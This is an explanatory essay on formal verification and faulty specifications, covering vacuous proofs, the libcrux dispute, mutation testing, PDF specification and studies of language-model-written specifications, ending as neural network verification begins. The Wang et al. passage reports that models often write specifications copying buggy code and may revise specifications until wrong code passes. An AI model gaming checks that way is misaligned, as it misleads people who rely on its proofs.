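CertiK's *The Move Prover* describes a proof that succeeded for the wrong reason. CertiK audits smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. One contract, written in the Move language, had a function that created a coin and stored the right to mint more of it in the owner's account. The specification required that, if the function finished successfully, the account would hold that right, and the Move Prover accepted it.

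CertiK then changed the code to destroy the minting right instead of storing it. The prover accepted this version too, and even accepted "false" as the postcondition, which no result can satisfy.

The cause was the specification of another function, which the contract called through the Aptos blockchain's standard library. This function returns the address of the account that owns the coin's code. The prover could not express the real value at the time, so somebody had specified that the function always returns address 0. The contract required its owner's address to be 0x1234, and the library required the same address to equal the function's result. No address satisfies both requirements, so the contract always aborted in the formal model. Any claim about its successful runs was then true because there were none, just as Hoare's division program satisfies every postcondition when y is 0.

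The contract's own specification was reasonable, but a faulty assumption about other code made the proof of the contract worthless. CertiK first worked around the fault by assuming that the function could return any address. This assumption was imprecise but contradicted nothing. The Aptos team later corrected the specification.

### Right requirements, wrong formulas

A leftpad function adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given width, usually so that columns line up on a screen. Let's Prove Leftpad, a project run by the writer of Computer Things, collects formally verified versions. Their proofs show that the output is as long as the requested width or the original text, whichever is longer, for some definition of length.

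A string's length only roughly matches its width on the screen. A Hebrew letter with three marks takes up one place, but the Lean version counts it as four characters and so adds three dashes too few. The proofs are valid and the programs meet their specifications, so the fault is within the proved part, in the specification.

A stronger specification would be hard to write. The core Unicode standard is 1,243 pages long, and whether people see lines as aligned also depends on the font, since five Ms are usually wider than five vertical bars.

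A formula can also contain an error that a single calculation would expose. One AWS function multiplies two 64-bit numbers, a and b, and returns an error if the product is too large. The specification instead checked whether their *sum* was too large. If a and b are both 2^32, the product is 2^64, which does not fit, but the sum is only 2^33. The proof still succeeded because the engineers had limited a to two values, 0 and the largest 64-bit number, to save time. For those values, the sum is too large whenever the product is. Priya and colleagues found the mistake when they removed the limit.

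### The dispute over libcrux

Cryspen writes the cryptographic library libcrux in Rust and verifies parts of it with F*, a language for programs and proofs. On 5 February 2026 the auditing firm Symbolic Software published *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), which reported bugs in Cryspen's libraries and objected to its marketing. A week later Bhargavan replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He wrote that recent bugs had been in a fallback for a platform-specific instruction and in an unverified wrapper, and that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". He also said Cryspen was revising its documentation to describe its guarantees more precisely.

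Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard method of agreeing on a secret key, meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. One step of ML-KEM takes a compressed number y of d bits, multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round correctly with whole-number division, we first add half the divisor, 2^(d−1). The specification instead added 1664, the right constant for the opposite operation, which divides by 3329. With d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gives (0 + 1664)/2 = 832 instead of 0.

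The Rust code used the correct constant, so a proof that it met this specification should have failed and revealed the mistake. But according to Symbolic Software, the build process accepted the proof without checking it. Another proof contained the false claim that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095, fit in one bit. The build process skipped the module containing this proof by default because checking it was slow, although the documentation listed the module as verified.

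Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) reported that a specification for multiplying x by y computed x² instead. Nearby unproved axioms described multiplication correctly. The definition contradicts one of them, that a number times zero is zero, because it gives 4 for x = 2 and y = 0. An attribute hid the definition from the solver, so the solver could not detect the contradiction. The running code used the processor's own multiplication and was unaffected.

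The same post described two faults in running code, both in unverified modules. One was in a signature check whose limit should have been 130,994. The code set the limit to 262,066, but the largest possible value was 131,072, so the check never rejected anything. Cryspen fixed both faults on 4 March and credited the person who found them.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen defects in the company's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Bhargavan's claim can still be true if "verified code" means code that runs, because none of the four caused an error in a running program. But a customer who relied on the documentation would have believed that someone had checked proofs that the build process skipped. Kobeissi's firm sells audits, which is a reason for caution, though anyone can check the arithmetic.

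Cryspen now promises in its *Security Policy* to publish an advisory for every release that fixes bugs. VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (2026), a vulnerability record from August, lists several corrected faults in running code, including an incorrect check on secret keys.

Bhargavan also described an older library, HACL*, which developers have used for nine years. Twice in that time they found errors in the specifications they had used to verify the proved part of the library, and they had to change both the code and the proofs.

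### Wrong requirements

At GSI, a particle accelerator centre in Darmstadt, a control program keeps people out of areas exposed to the beam and its radiation. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes how three teams worked on it independently. Engineers at GSI wrote the requirements, one team at CERN wrote the program and another verified it.

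When the verifiers found a discrepancy, they told the GSI engineers, who looked for the cause with the developers. The teams then corrected the program, the requirements or both, and the verifiers ran the proof again. The engineers also made the requirements less ambiguous by formalising them. One of their formats is a table of the conditions that switch each output on and off. If an output's on and off conditions can hold at the same time, the engineers have to add a rule for which takes priority, because otherwise the table does not determine the output.

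These discrepancies were in the part that CERN was verifying, but they came up before the verification was finished. Verification exposes a wrong requirement only when the program departs from it, because if the developers had implemented a wrong requirement correctly, the proof would have succeeded.

### Checking for vacuity

To find out whether a proof is vacuous, we can proceed as follows.

1. Look for one input that satisfies all the assumptions. For withdraw, b = 10 and a = 3 will do.
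2. Replace the postcondition with "false" and run the prover again. If the proof still succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other or the function never finishes.
3. For each assertion inside the code, look for a run that reaches it.

CertiK now routinely uses two options of the Move Prover that look for such contradictions, but it warns that they miss some.

Priya and colleagues used a tool that checks whether each assertion is reachable. In one proof about a priority queue, an engineer had joined two conditions with "and" instead of "or". The conditions could never both be true, so the assertion that depended on them was never tested. AWS's coverage report had shown the line as unreached, but apparently nobody noticed. Such reports are hard to act on because a line can be unreached for legitimate reasons. Checking reachability is also difficult because a compiler may delete an unreachable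 assertion before the tool can examine it.

The same check led them indirectly to a fault in the specification of a byte buffer. They had assumed that requests for memory always succeed, and the tool warned that some assertions were unreachable. When they allowed requests to fail, a proof that had succeeded produced a counterexample. The specification had used the buffer's length (the number of bytes in use) where it should have used its capacity (the number it can hold), so it allowed a buffer with a positive capacity and no memory. After the report, AWS reviewed all its proofs of this type and fixed numerous related problems.

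### Mutating the program

Mutation testing starts from a program that meets its specification. Someone makes a small change to the program, then tries to prove that the changed version, called a mutant, still meets the specification. Mutants that violate it are discarded, and someone has to decide whether users would accept any that survive. CertiK did mutation testing by hand when it destroyed the minting right.

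Suppose the first specification of withdraw is "result ≥ 0". We then add the clause "if a ≤ b, result = b − a", and later "if a > b, result = b".

| Mutant | First clause only | First two clauses | All three clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return b | Survives | Dies | Dies |
| Return 0 | Survives | Dies | Dies |
| Return b + a | Survives | Dies | Dies |
| Always return b − a | Dies | Dies | Dies |
| Return b − a if a ≤ b, otherwise 0 | Survives | Survives | Dies |

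With b = 10 and a = 3, the result should be 7. The first three mutants return 10, 0 and 13. These results violate the second clause but satisfy the first, because none is negative. Always returning b − a satisfies the second clause but gives −2 for b = 3 and a = 5, which violates the first.

Someone who had tried only the first four mutants would have stopped at two clauses. The fifth mutant satisfies both, yet a customer with £3 who asks for £5 gets nothing and loses the £3. The third clause rules out this mutant and also makes the first clause redundant, because b − a is at least 0 when a ≤ b, and b is never negative.

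Some surviving mutants are harmless. If a ≤ b, then |b − a| equals b − a. A mutant that returns the absolute value in that case therefore behaves exactly like the original, so no correct specification can reject it.

A prover can miss a proof that exists, so it is safer to ask for a counterexample before declaring a mutant dead. For the mutant that always returns b − a, one counterexample is a = 5 and b = 3.

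### Test cases and sanity theorems

We can also test a specification without a program, using test cases that each pair an input with an output. The tester decides in advance whether the specification should allow each pair. For b = 10 and a = 3, it should allow 7 and reject 10. A specification that rejects a pair it should allow excludes good behaviour, and one that allows a pair it should reject is partial. For example, with only the first two clauses, the specification wrongly allows the result 0 for b = 3 and a = 5.

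Whether a test exposes a wrong specification depends on the values chosen. The libcrux multiplication specification correctly gives 4 for 2 times 2, but also gives 4 for 2 times 3. Decompressing zero exposes the wrong constant when d = 1, but not when d = 11, because the wrong and right constants then both give 0. Symbolic Software's claim that the wrong and right formulas disagree on every input is therefore slightly too strong.

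Cryspen runs standard test cases on the Rust code, but not on the specification. The code had the right formula, so the tests could not reveal that the formula in the specification was wrong. Evaluating the specification on the same cases would probably have exposed the error.

The CERN verifiers' formal model had to include functions from Siemens that the control program called. Siemens hides the code for these functions, so the team used test cases to work out what the functions do.

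1. They read a function's documentation and simulated the function with different inputs.
2. They recorded the inputs and outputs in a diagram, cycle by cycle.
3. They translated the diagram automatically into assertions.
4. They wrote their own version of the function and proved that it satisfied the assertions.

They repeated this until the documentation, the diagrams and their version agreed. One such function took about 100 lines. The proof guarantees agreement only in the cases they simulated, so the hidden function might behave differently in others.

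A sanity theorem is a property that should be provable from the specification alone, and trying to prove it tests the specification. For withdraw, one such theorem is "result ≤ b", since nobody should gain money by withdrawing. It does not follow from the first two clauses. If b = 3 and a = 5, they allow any non-negative result, including 1,000, so the proof attempt reveals a gap that the first four mutants did not reveal. With the third clause, the theorem follows because the result is either b − a or b, and a is not negative.

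A sanity theorem covers every input, but when it fails, its author may fix the specification in the wrong way, for example by adding "result ≤ b" to it. The theorem would then hold trivially, and the function could still return 0 for the customer with £3.

### A second specification

Another check is to have two people independently write specifications from the same requirement, and then try to prove that each implies the other. A second author might describe withdraw by the cash p the machine pays out, where p = a if a ≤ b and p = 0 otherwise, and require result + p = b. This is equivalent to the three clauses. If the first author had written only two clauses, the proof of equivalence would have failed for a > b.

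The two specifications have to be independent. AWS corrected its multiplication proof by replacing the test on the sum with the model checker's own overflow test. But the library's multiplication function calls the same test when compiled for that model checker. Priya and colleagues point out that the new proof therefore checks none of the code that the library actually runs.

Even independent authors may make the same mistake if the original requirement is ambiguous or wrong.

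### Proving that the output is unique

We can prove for some programs that the specification allows only one output for each input. Suppose r₁ and r₂ are both allowed results of withdraw for the same b and a. If a ≤ b, the second clause makes both equal to b − a. If a > b, the third makes both equal to b. So r₁ = r₂ in both cases. The proof fails without the third clause, because 0 and 3 are then both allowed for b = 3 and a = 5.

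This proof covers all possible mutants at once. The original program meets the specification, so its output is the only one allowed, and any mutant that returns a different output for some valid input violates the specification.

A specification that contradicts itself allows no output, so a proof of uniqueness, which shows only that it never allows two different outputs, succeeds vacuously. We also need to show that it allows some output, which we can do by proving that a program meets the specification and always stops. Uniqueness is the wrong goal when users would accept several answers, as with a route planner that may return any shortest route.

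### What the checks cannot show

Suppose the bank has promised its customers an overdraft of £100. The three clauses are then wrong, because they require the function to refuse a customer with £3 who asks for £5. But the specification is not vacuous, it allows exactly one result, and it kills every mutant that returns anything different. The mistake will probably also appear in test cases written by the same engineer and in a second specification based on the same requirement.

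The checks also miss anything missing from both the program and the specification. Suppose the bank needs a record of every withdrawal, but the program never writes one. A mutant made by changing a formula in the program will not write one either, and the proof of uniqueness still succeeds because it covers only the returned balance.

All these checks compare a specification with something already written down, such as a program, a test case or another specification. The engineers would learn about the overdraft only by asking the bank or showing it examples. Priya and colleagues, who combined several tools with manual audits, wrote that they did not know what bugs remained in the AWS specifications.

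## Software that nobody has been able to specify in full

Once a bank decides whether to offer an overdraft, its engineers know what to write. A web browser raises far more questions like this, and many have no answer that everyone would accept. Galois, a contract research company that has worked on proofs for parsers and cryptographic code, argues in *Specifications Don't Exist* that this problem will keep verification out of most software even if proofs become easy to produce. The article began as part of a talk from late 2024, probably Mike Dodds's *Proofs in the Wild* (2024).

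In a thought experiment from Galois, hostile aliens demand a formally verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. Galois thinks humanity could manage this with a few billion dollars, because people already know how to verify a compiler. Then the aliens demand a verified web browser, and nobody can say exactly what a web browser must do.

1. Nobody can verify a program formally without a formal specification.
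2. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels have clean, agreed and stable specifications.
3. For most other software, nobody can write a precise and coherent specification.
4. Cheaper proofs do not supply missing specifications.
5. Cheap proofs will therefore spread through the first group of programs and then stop.

Galois lists five features that useful specifications tend to have. They use fairly simple mathematics, and people can reason with them in place of the system itself. They describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and the outside. Designers and users agree on them, and they change little when the system changes. The main requirement for a compiler is that the compiled program must behave as the source program does. A new optimisation changes the compiler but not this requirement, whereas a new browser feature usually changes what the browser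 is supposed to do.

The third premise is the controversial one. Galois means that there is reason to think no such specification can be written, at least with today's tools, and not just that nobody has written one yet. It concedes that even compilers seem easy to specify only because people have spent half a century working out how to do it.

Some of its evidence comes from Galois's clients. Clients asked for a specification produce a two-slide presentation, 7,000 pages of requirements, or both. When Galois finds that the system departs from these documents, the client replies that the difference doesn't matter or that the company changed that behaviour six months ago. When Galois asks whether a specification should allow some behaviour, the client has never thought about the situation. These anecdotes, told for comic effect, show that specifications are often missing, but not that nobody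 could write one.

### The PDF case

PDF is a better test because someone has tried to specify it. The format has a well-maintained standard, a huge stock of example files and many programs that read it. Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF as part of DARPA's SafeDocs project. It worked closely with the PDF Association, which develops the standard, and built a new language, DaeDaLus, for the purpose.

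Galois could not classify most of the files in a large collection of PDFs as clearly good or clearly bad. The clearly good files conform closely to the PDF standard, and someone malformed the clearly bad ones on purpose to exploit a weakness in a PDF reader.

It attributes this partly to incentives. If a file does not open, people tend to blame the program that failed to open it, not the one that created it. The makers of PDF readers therefore try to repair faulty files. Each reader repairs them slightly differently, so two readers may interpret the same file in different ways.

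Suppose a PDF invoice has a damaged index, the part of the file that records where each object begins. The file contains an old total of £100 and a newer one of £1,000. One PDF reader rebuilds the index using the first total it finds, and another uses the last. Someone writing a specification has three options.

| Rule for the damaged invoice | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Readers must reject it | Customers expect to open their invoices, and both readers now break the rule |
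| Readers must show £1,000 | The makers of the first reader have not agreed to this |
| Readers may show either total | Two people can see different totals on the same invoice |

The first rule excludes behaviour that users want, and the third allows behaviour that they don't. The second might be a good rule, but the makers of PDF readers would have to agree on it, and reach a similar agreement about every other way a file can be faulty.

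At the end of the project, Galois had a formal specification that described neither what real PDF readers do nor what Galois thought they should do. Galois could not see how to turn it into one that people would accept.

How easy a program is to specify depends less on the kind of program than on whether the parties involved can agree on what it should do. Galois lists parsers among the programs that are easy to specify, and a parser for a format that one company uses between its own servers may have an excellent specification, because the company can change both the files and the parser. PDF readers are parsers too, but they are hard to specify because thousands of parties would have to agree on the format, and none of them can give the others orders. Gernot Heiser's doubts about combining the proofs of seL4 and CompCert suggest that even compilers have some of this trouble.

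### Writing the specification first

One reply is that engineers should write a rigorous specification before they build anything. Galois mentions this in a footnote and doubts that it would usually be worth the cost.

Formalising requirements can expose problems in them. Category Labs found a bug in its rules for reserve balances before there was any code, and engineers at GSI made their safety requirements less ambiguous by formalising them. In both cases the task was narrow, and the people writing the rules had the authority to decide what those rules meant.

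PDF is a harder case for this reply because it has a standard, yet programs still produced faulty files and PDF readers accepted them. A formal standard might have helped, since developers of programs that create PDFs could have checked their output automatically. But a reader that rejected faulty files would still have lost users to one that opened them. Similarly, the C++ standard specified sorting, but a couple of thousand tests at Google still came to depend on an order it left open.

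Writing the specification first also doesn't help with software that already exists, and it requires answers to questions that may only come up once people use the system. But when a language model writes the code, deciding what the code should do becomes a larger part of the programmer's job, so writing a formal specification may take little extra work.

### Specifying a core

Another reply is to specify only a core. Galois accepts that most systems obey a formal specification for some core functionality. It says that outside this core, people soon cannot tell what the system should do, or whether its designer should care.

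How well the reply works depends on what the core consists of. If it is a set of inputs, someone could prove, for example, that a PDF reader correctly displays every file that conforms strictly to the standard. Conformity is then a precondition, so the theorem does not cover files that violate the standard, and Galois could not classify most of the files in its collection as good.

A core can also be a set of properties. "The reader never writes outside its own memory" applies to every file, so nobody has to settle what a PDF is in order to state it. Galois gives the example of the Rust compiler, which checks that safe Rust programs make no memory errors, whatever else they may do. The no-crash theorems that Anthropic and Theorem proved for 123 libraries are similar.

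Premise 3 is therefore true, at most, of complete specifications. Although it may be impossible to specify Chrome in full, we can specify that it never reads freed memory, and if proofs were easy to produce, proving this would be practical. The argument supports the narrower conclusion that easier proofs will not give us a browser or a PDF reader proved correct in everything it does. For example, a PDF reader proved to be memory-safe could still show a customer £100 when the bill is £1,000.

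### Kleppmann's prediction

On 8 December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He argued that for most systems, proofs have cost more than the bugs they would remove. He guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. He gave three reasons why this would change.

1. Language models will make proofs vastly cheaper.
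2. People will want proofs about code that models write, so that they can skip reviewing it.
3. Proof checkers are exact, which makes up for the unreliability of the models.

He considers proofs one of the best uses of a language model because of the third reason. A model may invent a step that does not follow, but the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. He imagined that programmers would eventually ignore AI-written code, as they now ignore the machine code a compiler produces.

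The first reason has held up well. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier stage, when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps but needed a human to manage the project. Less than a year after Kleppmann's post, Anthropic and Theorem had their 239 proofs. Investors have also put $70 million into &Truth and $295 million into Harmonic, both verification companies, according to Inc. Russia.

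Kleppmann expected the difficulty to move to the specification, since someone still has to know that the proved properties are the ones people care about. He counted this as progress because writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. He thought models could also help by translating between English and logic. The translation might lose some meaning, but he considered this "a manageable risk".

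Galois is more pessimistic than Kleppmann. It expects verified compilers and microkernels to follow quickly once proofs are easy to produce, after which "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." But Kleppmann's examples of verified software are a kernel, a compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack, all of which have good specifications, so the two disagree less than it seems, mainly about how much other software has good specifications too.

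According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein of the seL4 team, who now run the company Proofcraft, warn that developers who let AI automate their specifications may get a false sense of security.

### Specifications that copy the code

A model that writes a specification from the code alone is likely to describe what the code does. For the division program that always returns quotient 0 and remainder 0, the inferred specification would be "q = 0 and r = 0", which the program meets. If a specification describes the code exactly, the set of allowed behaviours, S, equals the set of behaviours the program has, T, so T ⊆ S holds whether or not the program is correct.

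Such a specification can still be useful when someone rewrites an old program and wants the new version to behave exactly like the old one. Galois notes that for some legacy systems, any change counts as a violation. But the specification can't be used to check whether the old behaviour was what anyone wanted.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often models make this mistake. They took 500 programming contest problems described in English and collected 1,403 C programs that people had written to solve them, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three models wrote specifications, and an automatic verifier tried to prove that the programs met them.

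For the correct programs, the models did best without the English description.

| What the model saw | Specifications the verifier could prove |
|---|---|
| Code only | 22.7% |
| Description and code | 18.5% |
| Description and the function's name and types | 9.3% |

In one problem, the task is to count the cells in a rhombus of order n. A rhombus of order 1 is a single cell, and each later order adds all the cells that share a side with the previous shape. The program returned 2n(n − 1) + 1, which is correct. When GPT-5.5 had only the code, it wrote a specification that the result equals that formula, and the verifier immediately proved that the program met it. When GPT-5.5 also had the problem description, it defined the count step by step, as the description does. The verifier could not prove that this definition gives the formula, because the proof requires induction.

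The specification that failed was more valuable. If the programmer had mistakenly written 2n(n + 1) + 1, the program would return 13 for n = 2 instead of 5. A specification copied from that code would also require 13, so the proof would succeed despite the error.

*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that most studies score a specification by whether a given program satisfies it, a measure that rewards copying. Some benchmarks instead require a proof that the generated specification is equivalent to a reference. Even the best models rarely succeed on these, though some failures may occur because equivalence is hard to prove, not because the specification is bad.

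The 903 wrong programs are a fairer test, because a specification faithful to the description should make the proof fail. Wang and colleagues gave each model the description and the wrong code without warning it that the code was wrong. They could classify the specification as faithful to the description for only 24.3 to 26.0 per cent of the programs, depending on the model. Many of the other specifications were not valid in the specification language.

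In 185 of the three models' 2,709 attempts, the verifier accepted a wrong program. The specification was too weak to exclude the bug in 74 of these cases, and in the other 111 it had followed the faulty code. The second error is more dangerous because a specification copied from the code looks complete, whereas a reader may notice that a weak one lacks a clause.

These figures are rough. The team classified the specifications by running test cases, a method that agreed only moderately with human judgement and left 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications unclassified. The models might also do better with extended reasoning, which the team turned off.

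Wang and colleagues then let the models revise their specifications with feedback from the verifier. This and a separate first step based only on the description raised the success rate from 18.5 to 24.3 per cent on correct programs and from 25.0 to 29.5 per cent on wrong ones. On the wrong programs, GPT-5.5 did slightly worse after the revisions than after the first step alone. When the code is wrong, a failed proof is the right result, but a model can easily take it as a reason to change the specification until the code passes.

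### Looking for intentions elsewhere

Besides code, a software project usually contains comments, tests, bug reports and a history of changes, all of which record something of what people wanted. If a comment describes one behavior and the code does another, at least one of them is wrong, and a model can detect the conflict without first determining which.

*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to software in which several computers or threads work at once. The team behind Microsoft's CCF wrote its TLA+ specification by hand, and some of Specula's developers had spent months writing such specifications for earlier projects. Specula uses language models to do all of this work.

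1. The models read the code, documents, tests, bug reports and history, and write down invariants, each with a note of where it came from.
2. They write a formal model of the system, detailed enough for those invariants.
3. Specula records runs of the real program and checks that the formal model allows them.
4. A model checker looks for a run of the formal model that breaks an invariant.
5. Specula tries to reproduce that run in the real program.

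An invariant can fail because the code has a bug, or because the formal model or the invariant itself is wrong. Specula revises the model and the invariant until it can identify the cause.

Cheng and colleagues applied Specula to 48 open-source systems and found 249 bugs. Its makers claim no false positives because Specula reproduced every bug in the real code. Reproducing a bug proves that the program behaves that way, but only the developers can confirm that they did not want it to. So far, 89 of the 249 bugs have been reported to the developers, who have confirmed 68 and fixed 24.

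The computers in a MongoDB database agree on a log using a method based on Raft, but MongoDB deliberately departs from the textbook version. In textbook Raft, a committed entry must be in durable storage, such as a disk, on a majority of the computers. MongoDB can be set to report an entry as committed once a majority has it in memory, which is faster but could lose the entry if those computers lose power. Cheng and colleagues observe that models often fall back on the textbook invariant, which would have flagged this deliberate choice as a bug. Specula found the change in the project's history and wrote a weaker invariant, that no computer reports an entry as committed before the entry is in its own log.

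In this case the history recorded a deliberate decision. If a programmer had weakened the guarantee by accident, the history would also have contained that change, perhaps with a confident message. A model that reads the history has to judge whether the change was intentional.

In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) tried something similar on the payment software of his Thai café. The software has to keep the till, the card terminal and the payment processor in agreement, even when messages get lost or a customer taps a card just as the staff cancel the sale.

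Dubray took the requirements from the code's comments and mechanisms. For example, no charge should be lost, nobody should pay twice, and a cancelled payment should stay cancelled. A model checker then explored a formal model of the software and its possible failures. Each run took less than a second because the model had at most 103 states. The audit found seven gaps in how the software handled failures, and Dubray reproduced three of them in real executions. Nearly all the gaps had the same root cause. When a payment's outcome is uncertain, the software saves a reminder to check it later, but on some paths it failed to save one before abandoning a payment that might still succeed.

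The audit worked because the comments described a purpose that the code failed to achieve. It missed another fault, of which the project contained no evidence. When Dubray sent a request to the payment processor's test service, the response had a different structure from the one the code expected, so a series of recovery steps could never run against the real service. His tests had not revealed this because they used an emulator, a program that imitates the terminal and the processor, which was built on the same false assumption as the code. He could find the fault only by checking that assumption against the processor's own service.

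Dubray warns that his study is circular in several ways. Claude models wrote the payment software, audited it and wrote the repairs, and he invented the programming pattern the software uses. But the main findings reflect badly on his own software, which makes them easier to believe.

### What a supplied rule is worth

An Anthropic experiment with 21 logic bugs measured how much it helps to know what a program is meant to do. Using informal correctness proofs, Claude Mythos 5 found eight of the bugs when it had to infer the rules and all 21 when it was given them. Help Net Security reports that the bugs came from four projects, most of them from the database SQLite and the image library image-png, that the model had three runs per bug, and that a bug counted as found if the model submitted an input on which the old and repaired programs behaved differently. The developers' repair thus served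 as the specification.

Two other methods depended even more on the rule. Without it, neither model-assisted fuzzing nor symbolic execution, which analyses many inputs at once by treating them as unknowns, found any bugs. Fuzzing found one bug with the rule, and in the symbolic execution trial the model found 13 by reading the code, but the tool confirmed only two.

In a separate round on current software, informal proofs revealed over a hundred bugs in Linux's eBPF verifier, the part of the kernel that decides whether a submitted program is safe to run there, and several dozen in the Rust compiler. These successes fit Galois' division of software. Safe Rust code must never access freed memory, and the eBPF verifier must never accept an unsafe program, so the model had to infer little about the intended behavior. Anthropic's researchers still consider it a challenge to form a hypothesis from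 the source code alone.

In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about everyday programming. They started from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI agent is given the problem description and the project's code, and must write a patch that passes tests it cannot see. For each problem, the team produced a formal specification, a version of the repair in a language that a verifier can handle, and a proof.

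Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0 per cent of the problems, or 425 of 500. Auditors, themselves language models, then looked for inputs on which an accepted patch behaved differently from the developers' own repair. Only 291 patches survived. The auditors had overturned 134, which is 26.8 per cent of all 500 problems and 31.5 per cent of the patches that had passed. (The paper describes 26.8 per cent as a share of the passing patches, which does not match its own totals.)

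The auditors rejected these patches using new tests, so the figure shows how weak the old tests were but doesn't directly measure what a proof would have caught. It may also be too high, because a problem description can leave some behaviour open, and a patch that differs from the developers' repair there could be just as acceptable to users.

The team then varied what the agent received.

| Help given to Claude Opus 4.8 | Problems solved, by the hidden tests |
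|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The places in the code that need changing | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |

The ranges cover three verification tools. Writing its own specification did not help the agent, but a correct specification cut failures from 15 per cent to about 5 per cent.

When the team asked the model for specifications alone, auditors approved an average of 56 per cent. The rejected specifications were usually partial, covering too few of the functions that the repair had to change. A specification might describe two functions perfectly and omit a third, so a program could meet it without solving the problem. Specifications from unsolved problems failed the audit more often than those from solved ones, at 92 per cent against 51 per cent.

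Wang and colleagues found that when a model's specification let a faulty program through, it was more often because the specification copied the program than because it required too little. Here the repair did not exist yet, so the model could not copy it, and the usual fault in its specifications was that they required too little.

The agents that wrote the correct specifications could see the developers' repair and the hidden tests, neither of which an engineer with a new problem would have. They revised each specification until it passed a long series of checks, including mutation testing. The team tried to remove anything that would reveal the repair, but a specification that settles every doubtful case must contain information that the original description lacked. Ma and colleagues state that nobody can guarantee that a specification matches an intention expressed only informally.

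### Checking a translation back into English

Kleppmann's "manageable risk" concerns cases where somebody has said clearly what they want and a model has to translate it. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this with 3,234 pairs, each with an English requirement and a formal statement. Some of the statements describe textbook programs in the verification language Dafny, and the rest are mathematical theorems in three proof assistants. In some pairs, the formal statement does not match the requirement.

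A verifier cannot detect that a specification misstates the requirement. In all 182 of the benchmark's faulty Dafny pairs, the program provably meets its specification. For example, one requirement is to remove the first element of an array, but the specification says to remove the last, so a program that removes the last element passes verification.

The obvious check is to show a language model the requirement and the formula and ask whether they agree. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 79.6 and 84.0 per cent in the four languages, where the score is the average of the share of good pairs it accepts and the share of bad pairs it rejects. Amster and colleagues suspected that reading "remove the first element" biases a model towards interpreting the formula that way. They therefore had one model translate the formula into English without seeing the requirement, and another compare the two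 English texts. For the array, the first model's translation stated that the result contains all elements except the last, and the second model detected the mismatch.

This raised the scores to between 87.9 and 93.1 per cent. About half of the gain came from telling the model which rewrites leave the meaning unchanged and what kinds of error to look for, since a single model given the same list scored between 83.0 and 88.9 per cent. Splitting the task helped stronger models less, and in a variant where the judge also saw the formula, it barely helped the strongest.

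Whether the risk is manageable depends on the use. On the Dafny pairs, the method rejected 94.5 per cent of the bad specifications and accepted 91.7 per cent of the good ones. Suppose a company checks 1,000 specifications, 100 of which are wrong. At these rates, the method would catch about 94 of the wrong ones, miss about six, and reject about 75 good ones, which somebody would then have to read. That is much less work than reading all 1,000, but for a pacemaker, six wrong specifications would be far too many.

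Faults in real projects may also be harder to spot than those in the benchmark, many of which the researchers made by changing a formula in a set way. And every pair in the benchmark has a requirement that somebody had already written down. Galois' clients could use the method to learn that a formula means something different from their 7,000 pages, but when they have never thought about a situation, there is no sentence to compare the formula with.

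## How properties of a neural network are proved

Nobody can write down exactly which arrays of pixels show a cat, so programmers train a neural network on labelled pictures. The network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training program changes them until the network labels most of the pictures correctly. Nobody has a full specification for the trained network, but people can still state and prove some of its properties.

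Verifying a neural network can mean verifying the code that runs it or the function that its weights compute. The code is ordinary software, mostly routines that multiply and add large tables of numbers. It has a clear specification because a formula defines the result of every layer. But a proof that the code follows the formula holds for any weights, including weights that make the network give every image the same label. A proof about the network's outputs therefore has to be about the function computed by a particular set of weights. That proof assumes that the code computes the function correctly, so the code becomes part of the trusted computing base.

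### Networks of ReLUs

Many networks consist of layers of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and applies ReLU to the total. If v is the list of values in one layer, the values in the next are ReLU(Wv + b), where W is the table of weights and b is the list of biases.

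Such a network is in one respect easier to reason about than most programs. It has no loops, so it always stops, and each ReLU has only two cases. Checking every case could therefore settle any claim made up of linear inequalities, so Rice's theorem does not make these claims undecidable.

A typical claim about a neural network N is that for every input x in some region, the output N(x) satisfies some condition. This is a Hoare triple in which the region is the precondition, the network is the program, and the condition on the output is the postcondition. A verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. It may find one, prove that there is none, or run out of time.

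### A network with two ReLUs

Suppose x1 and x2 are numbers between 0 and 1, and a network computes

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y  = h1 + h2
```

The claim is that y ≤ 1. For x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 0.8, for example, h1 is 0, h2 is 0.5 and y is 0.5.

The simplest method computes an interval for each value in the network. Since x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 both lie between −1 and 1. Each ReLU therefore returns a value between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but loose, because the method bounds h1 and h2 separately even though they can never both be large.

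Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 proves the claim.

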